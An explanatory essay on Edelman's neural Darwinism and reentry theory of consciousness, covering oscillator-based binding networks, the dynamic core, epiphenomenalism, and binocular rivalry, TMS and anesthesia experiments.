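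Timing can also matter without synchrony. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* (Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which "binding neurons" emerge during visual training. If one cell responds to a vertical edge and another to the letter T, a binding neuron fires when their signals reach it together after different delays, which happens when that edge is part of that T. This brings back dedicated cells for combinations, but learning creates them for the combinations that occur. The mechanism relies on the fixed firing sequences that Izhikevich and Edelman's group found in their 2004 simulation.

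*The Importance of Being Relevant*, a paper by psychologists, argues that the debate over binding sets too low a standard, because a cluster of features is not yet an object, however the brain joins them. An object must also persist, stand out from its surroundings and matter to what the person is doing. The paper proposes that reentrant processes select the relevant features, a role close to that of value in Edelman's theory.

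### Oscillators in machine learning

While neuroscientists continued to argue about synchrony, machine-learning researchers found uses for it. Many of them start from a model that the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in its cycle, which changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from oscillator j. Take two oscillators with the same natural speed, connected in both directions with strength J. The gap between them, φ, changes at the rate −2J sin φ. If J is positive, the gap closes and they fall into step. If J is negative, they move to opposite points in the cycle, which is a way to keep two objects apart.

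In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual units of a neural network with generalized Kuramoto oscillators, each an arrow that can rotate in several dimensions. They tested the network on finding objects in synthetic scenes without object labels. They scored how well its grouping of object pixels matched the true objects, where 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The rival methods include several that give the network separate slots, each meant to hold one object.

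| Test scenes | Oscillator network | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Textured objects | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Unfamiliar objects and textures | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| Camouflaged objects | 77.0 | 86.2 |

The oscillators are competitive but not the best overall. On a second measure, which reflects how well the outlines match, they scored 59.7 on the textured objects, compared with 68.7 for the best competing model. This is still a clear advance, because earlier synchrony-based networks had worked mainly on simple artificial images. Miyato and colleagues also report that their network solves Sudoku puzzles and is more robust to altered images.

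In *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025) better isolated the contribution of synchrony. Their network, KomplexNet, classifies overlapping handwritten digits. Each unit has a strength and a phase, and Kuramoto updates in the first layer push the two digits toward opposite phases. The same digit can have different phases in different images, so the phase marks which strokes belong together but not which digit they form. KomplexNet outperformed both an ordinary network and one whose units had phases but no Kuramoto updates. Feedback from later layers improved the synchrony and made the network more robust to noise.

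Unlike Edelman's models, KomplexNet learned to synchronize by adjusting its connections to reduce an error measure, which is low when the phases within each digit agree and the phases of different digits cancel out. This training required someone to supply the correct grouping of the pixels. In Edelman's terms this is instruction, although the network then has to group the pixels of new images by itself.

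Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, offer a way to combine the two sides of the biological dispute. In their theory, ordinary units represent how strongly neurons fire, and oscillators control the exchange of information between them. They derive a joint memory network in which both kinds of unit move toward a stable state. This shows that one mathematical model can combine rate and timing, but it is not evidence that brains combine them this way.

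### Why binding is not experience

The simulations show that reentrant connections can make separate areas respond consistently and keep the features of several objects apart, without a central area to direct them. The oscillator networks suggest that synchrony is also useful for more demanding images. Whether the brain binds features by synchrony remains open, and Roelfsema's recordings are a serious reason to doubt it.

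Edelman connected binding with consciousness because a conscious scene seems unified even though many brain areas contribute to it. Explaining that unity would remove one obstacle to a theory of experience. But the tests in these studies measured correlations, eye movements and the grouping of pixels, and a system could pass all of them without experiencing anything. If success at binding were evidence of experience, we would have to count it as evidence that a program that separates overlapping digits has experiences. Edelman and Gally are more careful about linking reentry to experience than about binding, writing only that researchers have "proposed" that experience follows from suitable reentrant activity.

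Synchrony can also accompany unconsciousness. Edelman and Gally describe how the anesthetic propofol makes slow oscillations in the thalamus and cortex highly synchronous. They cite the argument that this widespread synchrony keeps areas from doing different things at the same time, and so prevents the discriminations that consciousness requires. A theory of experience would therefore have to specify which patterns of synchrony matter, and the binding models don't address this.

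Some evidence also suggests that experience can occur without normal binding. *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum* recounts older clinical reports of how sight returns after injury to the back of the brain. Patients first saw motion without shape or color, and then colors that floated in space without belonging to any object. Next they saw parts of objects, such as the handle of a teacup, and the parts later joined into whole objects that took on the floating colors. The reports depend on patients' own descriptions, but if they are accurate, those patients were conscious of color and motion before their brains could bind them to objects.

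## Which components the theory requires for experience

In Edelman's theory, experience requires more than binding an object's features. Memories of what similar things have meant to the animal must also help form the scene, which is why he called it the remembered present. He proposed a particular circuit that joins perception to memory, so one can ask which parts of the theory are required for experience and which only explain how a brain comes to have that circuit.

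### From perception to a scene

Edelman gave his most detailed account in *The Remembered Present* (1989), and Fehlinger collected its main passages in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)* (2000). In 2011 Edelman and colleagues used the example of a thirsty giraffe approaching a water hole at dusk. A lion once attacked the giraffe in a similar place.

1. **Perceptual categorization.** Signals from the eyes, ears and moving limbs reach the cortex through the thalamus. Areas toward the back of the cortex sort them into kinds, such as water, fading light and rustling grass.
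2. **Signals from the body.** Older circuits, in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the limbic system (structures involved in drives and emotion), register thirst, heart rate and hormones. Edelman called these signals "self" and the signals about the outside world "nonself".
3. **Value-category memory.** The hippocampus and nearby structures compare self with nonself signals. Frontal, temporal and parietal areas of the cortex then sort and store the results. Edelman called these stored categories concepts, although they don't require language, because the brain forms them by sorting its own activity. The giraffe's memory of the attack is a set of altered connections that link dusk, water and rustling with fear.
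4. **The reentrant loop.** Connections in both directions join this memory to the areas that are categorizing current signals. The rustling activates groups that took part in the earlier attack, and their activity changes how the perceptual areas respond to the water and the grass. This happens before the new perception can alter the memory.
5. **The scene.** The water, the dusk and the rustling become parts of one dangerous situation, although none of them caused the others.

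These steps overlap and repeat continuously.

The loop in the fourth step distinguishes an animal that has experiences from one that does not. *The Interaction Of Perceptual Categorisation and Value-Category Memory Through Systemic Functional Linguistics* (2019) quotes a passage from Edelman's 1992 book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* in which he imagined an animal without the loop. The animal could still categorize what it saw, heard and smelled, and could even develop a value-category memory, but it could not link these events into an ongoing scene. A giraffe without the loop could presumably still learn to flee from the smell of lions, so learned fear is not enough to show that an animal has primary consciousness.

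Edelman thought the loop evolved around the time mammals and birds diverged from reptiles. In 1992 he said that most mammals and perhaps some birds have primary consciousness, but that lobsters do not. He was unsure about snakes, because he suspected that a cold-blooded animal's changing temperature might disrupt its value-category memory. He presented this as an amusing speculation, and no direct evidence supports it.

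### The dynamic core

The dynamic core is a constantly changing set of neuronal groups, mostly in the thalamus and cortex, that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The core's activity is integrated, because the groups act together, and differentiated, because the core as a whole can enter a very large number of different states.

Consciousness fades in slow-wave sleep, in widespread epileptic seizures and under propofol, even though the reentrant connections are intact and still carry signals. Edelman and Tononi attributed the loss in sleep and seizures to so many neurons firing together that the brain can enter far fewer states. Reentry therefore has to sustain varied activity as well as connect distant areas.

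An animal apparently has only one such core, which is puzzling because a second might help it track two predators at once. Edelman and colleagues suggested that this is because a single percept can quickly reach the systems for memory, planning and movement. Conscious Entities' *a unified theory of consciousness* (2011) offers a different reason, that an animal with more than one plan of action would be at a clear disadvantage, since a giraffe, for example, can't both flee and drink.

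Integrated information theory grew out of the dynamic core hypothesis, according to the review *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness*. It measures a system's level of consciousness by a single quantity, Φ, and, unlike Edelman's theory, does not specify a physiological basis. *Theories and measures of consciousness* (Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2006), which Edelman coauthored, analyzed Φ and two other measures of complexity in neural systems. It found that no single measure was adequate and that some aspects of consciousness would probably resist measurement altogether. On Edelman's view, then, a high score is not enough to make a system conscious, because the system also needs the right mechanism.

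### Sorting the components

Edelman often described in the same passage how conscious brains evolve, develop and operate. The table sorts eight components by whether they are necessary for experience itself, necessary only for the origin of a brain that has experiences, or merely typical of such brains. Its quotations from 1989 and 2003 appear in Fehlinger's collection and in Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, and those from 2011 come from Edelman's paper with Gally and Baars. "Inference" marks a classification that none of these passages states.

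| Component | What Edelman wrote | What it is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate repertoires | 2003: selection occurs "among a set of circuits in the core repertoire" | A large range of states is necessary for experience, and degenerate circuits for the brain's origin (inference) |
| Developmental selection | 1989: higher functions are "mediated by developmental and somatic selection"; 2011: it produces "a primary repertoire for further selection" | The brain's origin (inference) |
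| Experiential selection | 2003: variants are "differentially selected through changes in synaptic efficacy" | The brain's origin (inference) |
| Value | 1989: current perception interacts with "value-dominated memory"; 2003: selection is "necessarily constrained" by value systems | The memory is necessary for experience, and active value systems for the brain's origin (inference) |
| Global mapping | 1989: memory connects to maps for "current sensory input and motor response" | The brain's origin; current movement is only typical (inference) |
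| Reentry | 2003: consciousness results from "reentrant interactions in the dynamic core" | Experience |
| Thalamocortical system | 2011: its connections are "a necessary structural basis for dynamic reentry" | Experience in mammals; the tissue itself may be only typical (inference) |
| A body | 2011: body and world matter "particularly when considering the evolution and development" of these structures | The brain's origin (inference) |

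Edelman's argument for selection supports treating it as an account of how the brain came to be organized, rather than as a requirement for experience. In 2011 he and his colleagues reasoned that conscious brains must cope with endless novelty, and that evolution was unlikely to have produced an instructive mechanism for this. Their argument gives no reason to deny experience to a brain that acquired the same organization in another way. One kind of selection is part of ongoing experience, because circuits within the core compete and each core state gives way to another. But this competition requires only that alternatives exist at the time, regardless of how they arose.

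In 1989 Edelman described primary consciousness as the "ongoing discrimination of present perceptual categorizations by a value-dominated self-nonself memory", so value-category memory is part of what he meant by experience. It is less clear whether value systems must also be active during the experience. In the 2011 paper, value systems continuously constrain selection in the core and have an important role in emotion. Damage to the brainstem's activating system causes coma, but this does not show that value signals are necessary, because that system also keeps the thalamus and cortex responsive.

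In a passage that appears in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, Edelman and Tononi suggested that bodily signals supply the first dimensions along which a young brain makes discriminations. The 2011 paper also traces the sense of self to constant signals from the muscles and other parts of the body. But it allows a conscious scene to come entirely from stored memories, and it says that intending to move engages the same motor components as moving. An animal can therefore have experiences while lying still. These texts leave open whether it could have them after losing every signal from its body.

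Edelman said in 1992 that animals without "a cortex or its equivalent" lack primary consciousness, provided that evolution found only one route to it. The words "or its equivalent" and his hope of building a conscious machine both imply that the pattern of connections matters more than the tissue.

Cases of brain damage partly test this sorting. The 2011 paper cites people who remained conscious after losing the hippocampus, the cerebellum or an entire cerebral hemisphere. The loss of the hippocampus is compatible with Edelman's account if the hippocampus helps to form value-category memories but is not needed to use them. It is harder to explain how consciousness survives the loss of the frontal cortex, because in 2003 he placed value-category memory in "more frontally located" systems. His 1989 list also included temporal and parietal areas, which may be enough to sustain the loop. If so,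 the contrast between the back and the front of the cortex is only approximate.

Other summaries of the theory also center on reentry. In 2005, Anil Seth and Bernard Baars compared the theory with widely recognized properties of consciousness. They located consciousness in reentrant interactions within the thalamocortical system, and thought these interactions benefit an animal by linking current events to its history of value-dependent learning. A later table by Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne, in A&O's *CONSCIOUSNESS*, lists Neural Darwinism and the dynamic core as separate theories. The entry for Neural Darwinism requires reentrant interactions "reflecting a history" of value-dependent learning, while the one for the dynamic core mentions only integration and differentiation. A brain with no such history could therefore meet the dynamic core's criteria but not Neural Darwinism's.

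### Would an exact copy be conscious?

Suppose a machine builds an exact copy of an adult giraffe, atom by atom. The copy has never grown, learned or met a lion, but its synapses have the same strengths as the original's, including those that link dusk and rustling with fear.

None of the passages in the table covers such a case, but the most natural inference is that the copy would be conscious. Edelman held that experience depends on the activity of the dynamic core, and the copy's core would at first behave exactly like the original's. The copy would also have a working value-category memory, if that term means the present arrangement of its connections rather than a record of events that happened to it.

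In 2003 Edelman wrote that an animal's "phenotypic properties and life history" enable it to know what it is like to be that animal, which seems to suggest that experience requires a real history. But the passage, reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), is about why a description can't give a reader someone else's experience. Edelman doesn't say there that history contributes anything beyond the traces it leaves in the brain. If experience did require a real history, two giraffes with identical core activity could differ in whether they felt anything, which would be strange.

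History may still matter to what the copy's experiences are about. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning creating a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. He argued that the copy could not mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them through contact with the world. Edelman and colleagues likewise held that conscious states are about things because of the core's ties to signals from the world. They could accept that the copied giraffe feels fear but deny that it remembers a lion.

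Edelman also thought that no two individuals could have identical core activity, because the core can be connected in so many ways. This makes the copy practically impossible, but it doesn't change what the theory implies about it. If the inference is correct, developmental and experiential selection explain how brains become conscious but are not part of what consciousness is.

### Why the simulations do not count

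Darwin III had varied circuits, value and reentry, and it learned to sort objects, but Edelman did not regard it as conscious. In his 1992 book, he argued that sorting is not enough, describing perceptual categorization as a nonconscious process that even automata can perform. Darwin III had no store of concepts and no loop through which such a memory could reshape current perception. The models of visual cortex linked color, shape and motion, but they also lacked this kind of memory. Applying Edelman's criteria to these models is an inference.

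This explanation works for those simulations but is hard to extend. A programmer could add a small memory, perhaps only a few hundred units, that sorts the network's own activity by value, and connect it in both directions to the perceptual maps. The network would then have small versions of every component Edelman considered necessary, yet few people would consider it conscious.

Edelman could reply that such a small network cannot support a dynamic core, because it cannot enter enough different states. But he gave no minimum number, and according to his own group's analysis, no single measure would identify one. Edelman and colleagues also left open how many simulated neurons a conscious machine would need. They thought a fairly small number might be enough for one mental property, such as imagery.

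Edelman could not exclude the program merely because its neurons are simulated. His 2003 remark that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane" was about descriptions, not working devices, and the conscious machine that he and his colleagues proposed would also have a simulated brain, connected to a body that explores its surroundings. It is therefore much easier to tell from the theory what the early simulations lacked than when an improved one would have enough for experience.

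### Neural activity causes, experience does not

Edelman used C′ for the activity of the dynamic core and C for the accompanying experience. He held that C′ "entails" C, meaning that whenever the activity occurs, so does the experience. In his account, C has no effects, and C′ causes the animal's movements and the core's next state.

For example, when the giraffe hears the rustling, its core enters a state that entails fear. That state makes its muscles tense and leads to another core state, which entails the experience of running. The core's activity, not the fear that accompanies it, causes the running.

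Edelman reached this view because he wanted a biological account without what the 2011 paper calls "strange physics". If neural activity fully explains every movement and every later brain state, experience can cause nothing unless it somehow acts on neurons too. He and his colleagues concluded that people who think their experiences make them act are under a "causal illusion". They accepted speaking as if experiences were causes, as long as everyone understood that the underlying neural activity is the actual cause.

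He denied that this makes experience meaningless. Conscious states, he wrote, are "informational even if not causal", because each one is a discrimination among many possible states. Warmth, for instance, feels different from blue or the smell of smoke. People also need the language of experience to tell one another about their core states, which they cannot observe directly.

Philosophers call this kind of view epiphenomenalism, which holds that physical events produce experiences but experiences have no effects. Zeman (2004), in a review of Edelman's book *Wider than the sky*, thought the account made Edelman both an epiphenomenalist and a property dualist, someone who holds that the brain's conscious properties differ in kind from its physical ones. Zeman doubted that Edelman would be comfortable with either description.

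Edelman could have avoided epiphenomenalism by saying that the fear is the core activity, since it would then cause whatever the activity causes. According to Cooper's *Wider than the Sky*, another review of the same book, Edelman rejected this identity and treated experiences as properties of core states. His later position is less clear. In *The embodiment of mind*, Edelman (2006) sought an account in line with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described consciousness as "a state of the body, a state of nerves". If Quine's phrase is taken literally, experience should have effects, because states of nerves do.

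### The hard problem

The "hard problem", as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is why brain activity is accompanied by any experience at all. Cooper argues that Edelman's word "entails" conceals this question. One statement can entail another by logic, as "it is raining" entails "it is not the case that it is not raining". But people also say that reaching a goal entails hard work, although someone could conceivably reach it by magic. If C′ (the brain activity) entails C (the experience) only in this looser sense, then a zombie, a creature with all of C′ and no experience, is logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. Edelman would then have stated that certain brain activity goes with experience without explaining why.

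Edelman replied that the problem is badly posed because it requires a theory to make its reader feel what the theory describes. An expert's detailed explanation of how people respond to wine will not give anyone the taste. He also compared the existence of experience with the fact that there is something rather than nothing, which physics has never explained and does not need to explain to make progress. In 2011 he and his colleagues added that the problem needs "a cure" instead of a solution once researchers recognize experiences as reliable correlates of discriminations in the core.

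The reply about wine corrects a misunderstanding, but Chalmers's question does not depend on that misunderstanding. Someone can accept that no description will convey the taste of wine and still ask why tasting it feels like anything. The comparison with physics is a more candid answer, because it treats the link between brain activity and experience as a fact that may have no further explanation. That position is respectable, but it does not solve the problem. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who runs Closer To Truth, is hesitant about the comparison because the existence of the universe is partly a question about what happened, while experience is happening now. He adds that Edelman leaves neuroscience only what Chalmers called the easy problems.

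Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that some discriminations are unconscious, so discrimination alone can't explain experience. They say that conscious discriminations are of a higher order and draw on the whole core, which allows an animal to plan for novel situations. This explains why conscious discriminations are more useful, but not why they feel like something.

### Can evolution favor something that does nothing?

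Natural selection favors traits because of their effects. If experience has no effects, a giraffe that feels fear should survive no better than one that has the same brain activity and feels nothing. Evolution then could not have selected experience for its usefulness, although Edelman often presented consciousness as an evolutionary advantage. According to Cooper, Edelman tried in his 2004 book to show that consciousness has effects but did not succeed.

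Edelman answered that evolution selected the neural activity. Reentrant circuits spread because they helped animals discriminate among complex situations and plan for them, and experience came with the circuits as a property of their activity. This answer is good but limited. Selection can spread a useless property if it always accompanies a useful one. For example, hearts evolved because they pump blood, and the pumping also produces the sound of the heartbeat.

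But the answer doesn't explain why experiences fit their circumstances so well. William James made this point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Injuries usually hurt, and drinking when thirsty is usually pleasant. If feelings had no effects, evolution would have had no reason to prevent the reverse, in which an animal avoided burns just as well but enjoyed them. Edelman could reply that each core state entails its own feeling, so the activity that makes an animal avoid burns could not have felt pleasant. That may be true, but his theory doesn't explain why a particular state entails pain instead of pleasure.

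Giving experience causal power also has drawbacks. *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, a 2026 paper, argues that experiences are nonmaterial products of neural systems and that they influence later neural processing without exerting any physical force. Natural selection could then act on experience. But this requires a neuron to behave differently because of something that exerts no force on it, and the paper leaves the physical nature of experience open. Edelman's view avoids this difficulty, as does the view he rejected, that experience is identical to core activity.

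On Edelman's account, core activity, not the fear itself, produces the words "I am afraid", so a zombie with the same activity would say them just as sincerely. Edelman still regarded such reports as necessary for studying consciousness. They are reliable evidence only if the same activity always entails the same experience, an assumption of his theory that no report could confirm.

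## Binocular rivalry: testing the link between reentry and experience

According to Edelman, experience accompanies a certain kind of reentrant activity. To test this, researchers need a person's experience to change while as much else as possible stays the same. Binocular rivalry nearly meets this requirement. If one eye sees red vertical stripes and the other sees blue horizontal ones, the two pictures rarely blend for long. Most people see one of them for a few seconds and then the other, although the light reaching their eyes stays the same.

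Edelman and Gally attribute the alternation to changes that build up in active neurons and synapses. They add that reentrant circuits with inhibitory connections can let one pattern of activity suppress its competitors. Attention can influence rivalry, but only up to a point. The picture a viewer concentrates on eventually disappears, even though a listener can follow one of two voices indefinitely (Blake and Logothetis, 2002).

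### Two gratings, two flicker rates

Edelman's group published two rivalry experiments, in 1998 and 1999, using magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG records the weak magnetic fields of active neurons through sensors around the head. Each eye was shown a striped grating that flickered at its own steady rate. Suppose a red grating flickers 7 times a second and a blue one 9 times. Neurons that respond to the red grating then produce a rhythm of 7 cycles per second, which serves as its tag. The participants reported which grating they saw, and the researchers compared each tag when participants saw its grating and when they did not.

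The 1998 experiment used 148 sensors to record from seven participants. Many sensors, from the back of the head to the front, detected both tags all the time. But at many of them, a tag's power was 50 to 85 percent lower when the person did not see its grating than when they did.

Srinivasan, Russell and colleagues (1999), in *Increased Synchronization of Neuromagnetic Responses during Conscious Perception*, tested eleven people and also measured coherence, which shows how consistently two signals keep the same timing relative to each other. To calculate it, researchers cut the recordings into segments and find the strength and phase of the tag in each one. If the complex numbers Xₖ and Yₖ represent the tag at two sensors in segment k, the coherence is

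C = |Σₖ XₖYₖ*|² / (Σₖ|Xₖ|² × Σₖ|Yₖ|²).

The asterisk reverses the sign of Y's phase, so each product contains the phase difference between the sensors. With four segments of equal strength, C is 1 if one sensor lags the other by the same amount in all four. If the lag shifts by half a cycle in one segment, C falls to (3 − 1)²/16 = 0.25.

When people saw a grating, Srinivasan and colleagues found a "marked increase" in coherence at its flicker rate between widely separated sensors, both within and between hemispheres. Power also rose significantly at several sensors, including some over the temporal and frontal lobes.

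The theory's claim that experience depends on coordination between distant areas would have been hard to maintain if coherence had stayed the same or fallen when a grating became visible, or if only sensors over visual cortex had shown a change. Even these results would not have refuted the theory outright, because MEG sums the activity of very many neurons and could miss coordination between small groups.

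### Does coherence show reentry?

Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2011 that reentrant activity "presumably" generates and maintains this synchrony. The caution was appropriate, because two areas can become more coherent without exchanging any signals. Both follow the same flicker. Suppose each sensor detects the tag with power S, along with unrelated noise of power N at the same frequency. If each area follows the flicker with a constant delay, the expected coherence over many segments is

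C = (S/(S + N))².

| Tag power relative to noise | Coherence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 |

A stronger response to the flicker in each area is enough to raise coherence, though Srinivasan and colleagues pointed out that coherence can also change independently of power. The best evidence of coordination would be pairs of sensors that became more coherent while their power stayed constant. Even this would not show reentry, because coherence is the same when the two signals are swapped and so cannot distinguish a two-way exchange from a signal that travels in one direction.

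Two sensors can also detect the same patch of active cortex. This problem is worst for sensors less than about 15 centimeters apart, so choosing widely separated pairs reduced it. Still, another MEG team later concluded that flicker tags mainly drive early visual cortex, and found no evidence of a widespread synchronized network.

Other results fall in between. In *Waves of consciousness*, Cosmelli, David and colleagues (2004) also tagged rival images and found that patterns of synchronous activity across the brain followed what people saw. In *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, Bock, Fesi and colleagues (2019) estimated where in the brain the tagged signals came from. In ten people, the signals from each eye in primary visual cortex and across higher visual areas in the temporal lobe rose and fell with perception. This finding is stronger evidence for a change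 across much of the visual system than for one that includes the frontal lobes.

### Attention and report

Attention is another possible explanation. Chen, Seth and colleagues (2003), from Edelman's own group, showed in *The power of human brain magnetoencephalographic signals can be modulated* that attention alone can strengthen or weaken a flicker tag. A picture that becomes visible during rivalry probably also attracts attention, so the tag may measure attention as well as experience.

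The participants also had to press a button to report what they saw. The movement doesn't produce a rhythm at the flicker rate, so it cannot explain the result. But deciding what to report could direct extra attention to the visible grating and strengthen its tag.

Researchers can use reflexive eye movements instead of reports to tell which picture a person sees. If the two pictures drift in opposite directions, the person's eyes tend to follow the visible one. Stefan Frässle and colleagues combined this method with brain scans in 2014. Frontal areas responded to changes in perception when people reported them, but this response largely disappeared when people only watched. Activity in visual and parietal areas remained. In 2015, Jan Brascamp and colleagues designed rival images so similar that people did not notice the switches between them, and again found almost no frontal response.

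In a 2022 study, however, Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques during rivalry. The monkeys didn't report what they saw, but the researchers could still tell which image it was from the firing of groups of neurons. Brain scans could easily miss such a pattern because they average over many cells that respond to different images. The no-report studies therefore suggest that much of the frontal response is due to reporting, but not that the frontal lobes carry no information about what someone sees.

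Flicker tags can also be used without reports. In *Tracking rivalry with neural rhythms*, Laukkonen, Lewis-Healey and colleagues (2024) combined tags from many scalp electrodes to follow perception during rivalry. This method could be used to repeat the 1999 experiment without button presses.

Mokri, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha oscillations mediate inhibitory control and perceptual transitions during binocular rivalry*, found that activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second weakened before the visible picture changed, so the weakening can't be a result of the new percept. They link this rhythm to inhibition, so their finding suggests that a switch begins when inhibition weakens, whether or not coordination between distant areas then increases.

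### Rivalry below the level of experience

Xu, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Rivalry-Like Neural Activity in Primary Visual Cortex in Anesthetized Monkeys*, found rivalry-like activity in animals that were presumably unconscious. Competition between the two eyes' signals is therefore not enough for experience. This is consistent with Edelman's theory, because competition within an early visual area alone would not involve the loop to value-category memory that the theory requires.

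In awake monkeys, the share of neurons that follow perception rises from early to late visual areas. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* reviews studies in which most cells followed perception in the object-selective part of the temporal lobe, far fewer did in primary visual cortex, and single-cell recordings found no such cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. But in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, Yildirim and Schneider (2023) scanned three people and found that activity in parts of the LGN connected to each eye did follow perception.

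Signals from the cortex back to the LGN might explain the conflict. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow, which depend on the signals arriving in an area as well as on the firing of its cells. Activity in the many fibers from the cortex could therefore appear in a scan of the LGN without much affecting the LGN's output. This activity would be a sign of reentry, but differences between species and methods could also explain the conflict.

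### Disrupting the signals that return

To find out whether perception needs returning signals, researchers have to interfere with them. In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh did this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly activates or disrupts the cortex beneath it. A pulse over area V5, which responds to motion, can make a person see a moving flash of light. Pascual-Leone and Walsh followed this pulse with a weaker one over primary visual cortex (V1). When the second pulse came about 10 to 30 milliseconds after the first, people often saw no movement or no flash. A V1 pulse before the V5 pulse did not have this effect.

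The order matters because V1 normally sends signals to V5. In this experiment the activity began in V5, so if signals only needed to travel forward, V1 should have been unnecessary. The natural explanation is that V5 had to send a signal back to V1 and the second pulse disrupted its arrival. This result is much better evidence that returning signals contribute to experience than coherence is. But the experiment tested a single return signal, whereas Edelman's reentry is an ongoing exchange.

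V1 may also not be necessary for every visual experience. In 2014, Chiara Mazzi and colleagues reported that stimulating the parietal cortex could make people with V1 damage see flashes in the blind part of their visual field. Other loops might have taken over, so this result is stronger evidence against a special role for V1 than against reentry.

Experiments on mice can target cells more precisely. In 2021, Lisa Kirchberger, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues trained mice to find a figure on a background, and used light to silence V1 at chosen moments. V1's earliest activity was nearly enough for the mice to find a simple figure that stood out by contrast, but they also needed its later activity to find one that differed from the background only in texture. Silencing higher visual areas weakened the extra firing that figures normally produce in V1, which indicates that part of this firing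 depends on signals from those areas.

The upper branches of large cortical neurons receive many of the signals that return from other areas. In 2016, Naoya Takahashi, Matthew Larkum and colleagues found that activity in these branches predicted whether mice would detect a weak whisker movement. Suppressing that activity made the mice less sensitive, and increasing it made them report movements that had not occurred.

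The mouse experiments show that returning signals and the branches that receive them affect what an animal detects. It is a further inference that they affect what the animal experiences, because a mouse might lick for a reward after detecting something unconsciously. Edelman's theory allows for this, since he held that perceptual categorization can be unconscious.

All these experiments also concern loops within or close to the sensory areas. *Cortical Neural Synchronization Underlies Primary Visual Consciousness of Qualia* (Babiloni, Marzano and colleagues, 2016) describes neuroscientist Victor Lamme's rival theory, in which local exchanges between higher and lower visual areas are the basis of visual consciousness. The evidence from V5 and V1 supports Lamme's theory at least as well as Edelman's. To favor Edelman's theory, an experiment would have to block signals from value-category memory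 while leaving local loops intact, and show that experience disappears.

### Feedback under anesthesia

Anesthetics can remove experience, so researchers can check which signals they affect. In 1998, Lamme and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys. Under anesthesia, the cells still responded to the orientation of lines, but they no longer fired more strongly for a figure than for its background. Anesthesia therefore disrupted the effects of context, which probably depend on returning signals, more than it disrupted the signals coming in from the eyes.

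Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum reported a possible mechanism in 2020. Stimulating the upper branches of large neurons strongly affected the cell bodies in awake mice but had little effect on them under any of three anesthetics. Under anesthesia, returning signals might therefore still reach the neurons but no longer influence their output.

In 2013, UnCheol Lee, George Mashour and colleagues found that propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all reduced the influence of frontal areas on parietal areas in people more than they reduced influence in the opposite direction. The researchers estimated influence in each direction from scalp recordings by calculating how well past activity in one area predicted later activity in the other.

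Ketamine makes this result harder to interpret. People under ketamine anesthesia don't respond, but they often describe vivid dreams when they wake. If they had experiences while frontal feedback was weak, that feedback cannot be necessary for experience in general. It may matter more for responding to the world.

Brain complexity, a different measure, does classify ketamine correctly. It is high when brain areas interact but also do different things. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) reviewed 182 studies of it in *Consciousness and complexity*. Complexity was high in wakefulness, in dreaming sleep and under ketamine, and it fell in deep sleep, in seizures and under anesthetics that abolish experience. This strongly supports Edelman and Tononi's claim that the dynamic core must be both integrated and differentiated. The evidence for reentry is less direct, because the measures do not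 isolate signals that return to earlier areas.

### The Cogitate test

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two other theories, the global neuronal workspace and integrated information theory. Supporters of both helped design the test and committed to predictions in advance. The 256 participants had brain scans, MEG or recordings from electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for certain targets, so the researchers could also study clearly visible pictures that required no response.

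Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. The workspace theory predicted brief bursts of activity in prefrontal cortex, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

Visual areas stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, as integrated information theory predicted, and frontal areas carried information about what kind of picture it was, as the workspace theory predicted. But the consortium did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicted. The burst of activity that the workspace theory predicted when the picture disappeared was also mostly missing, and prefrontal activity carried little information about some features that people could see, such as which way a face was turned.

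This was not a test of Edelman's theory, and he made no such prediction about synchrony. He expected the dynamic core to change within fractions of a second, so a brief link between areas could fit his account. But he and his colleagues cited synchrony between distant areas as evidence for the core. If someone can see a face for a second and a half without sustained synchrony between the areas that respond to it, synchrony is not a reliable sign of continuing experience. Experience could still depend on reentrant signals that do not synchronize the areas they connect, but the 1999 result would then be weaker support for the theory.

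The missing synchrony may also reflect the limits of the recordings. Few patients had electrodes in both areas needed for a given comparison, and MEG can miss coordination between small populations of neurons. Every picture was also easy to see, so the test could not compare brain activity when people did and did not experience the same picture, as rivalry experiments can.

### People without a corpus callosum

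The corpus callosum was Edelman's standard example of reentry, yet Edelman and Gally call its "dispensability" perhaps its most remarkable feature. People who never developed it, or whose surgeons cut it, clearly still have experiences, so experience doesn't depend on this particular set of reentrant fibers.

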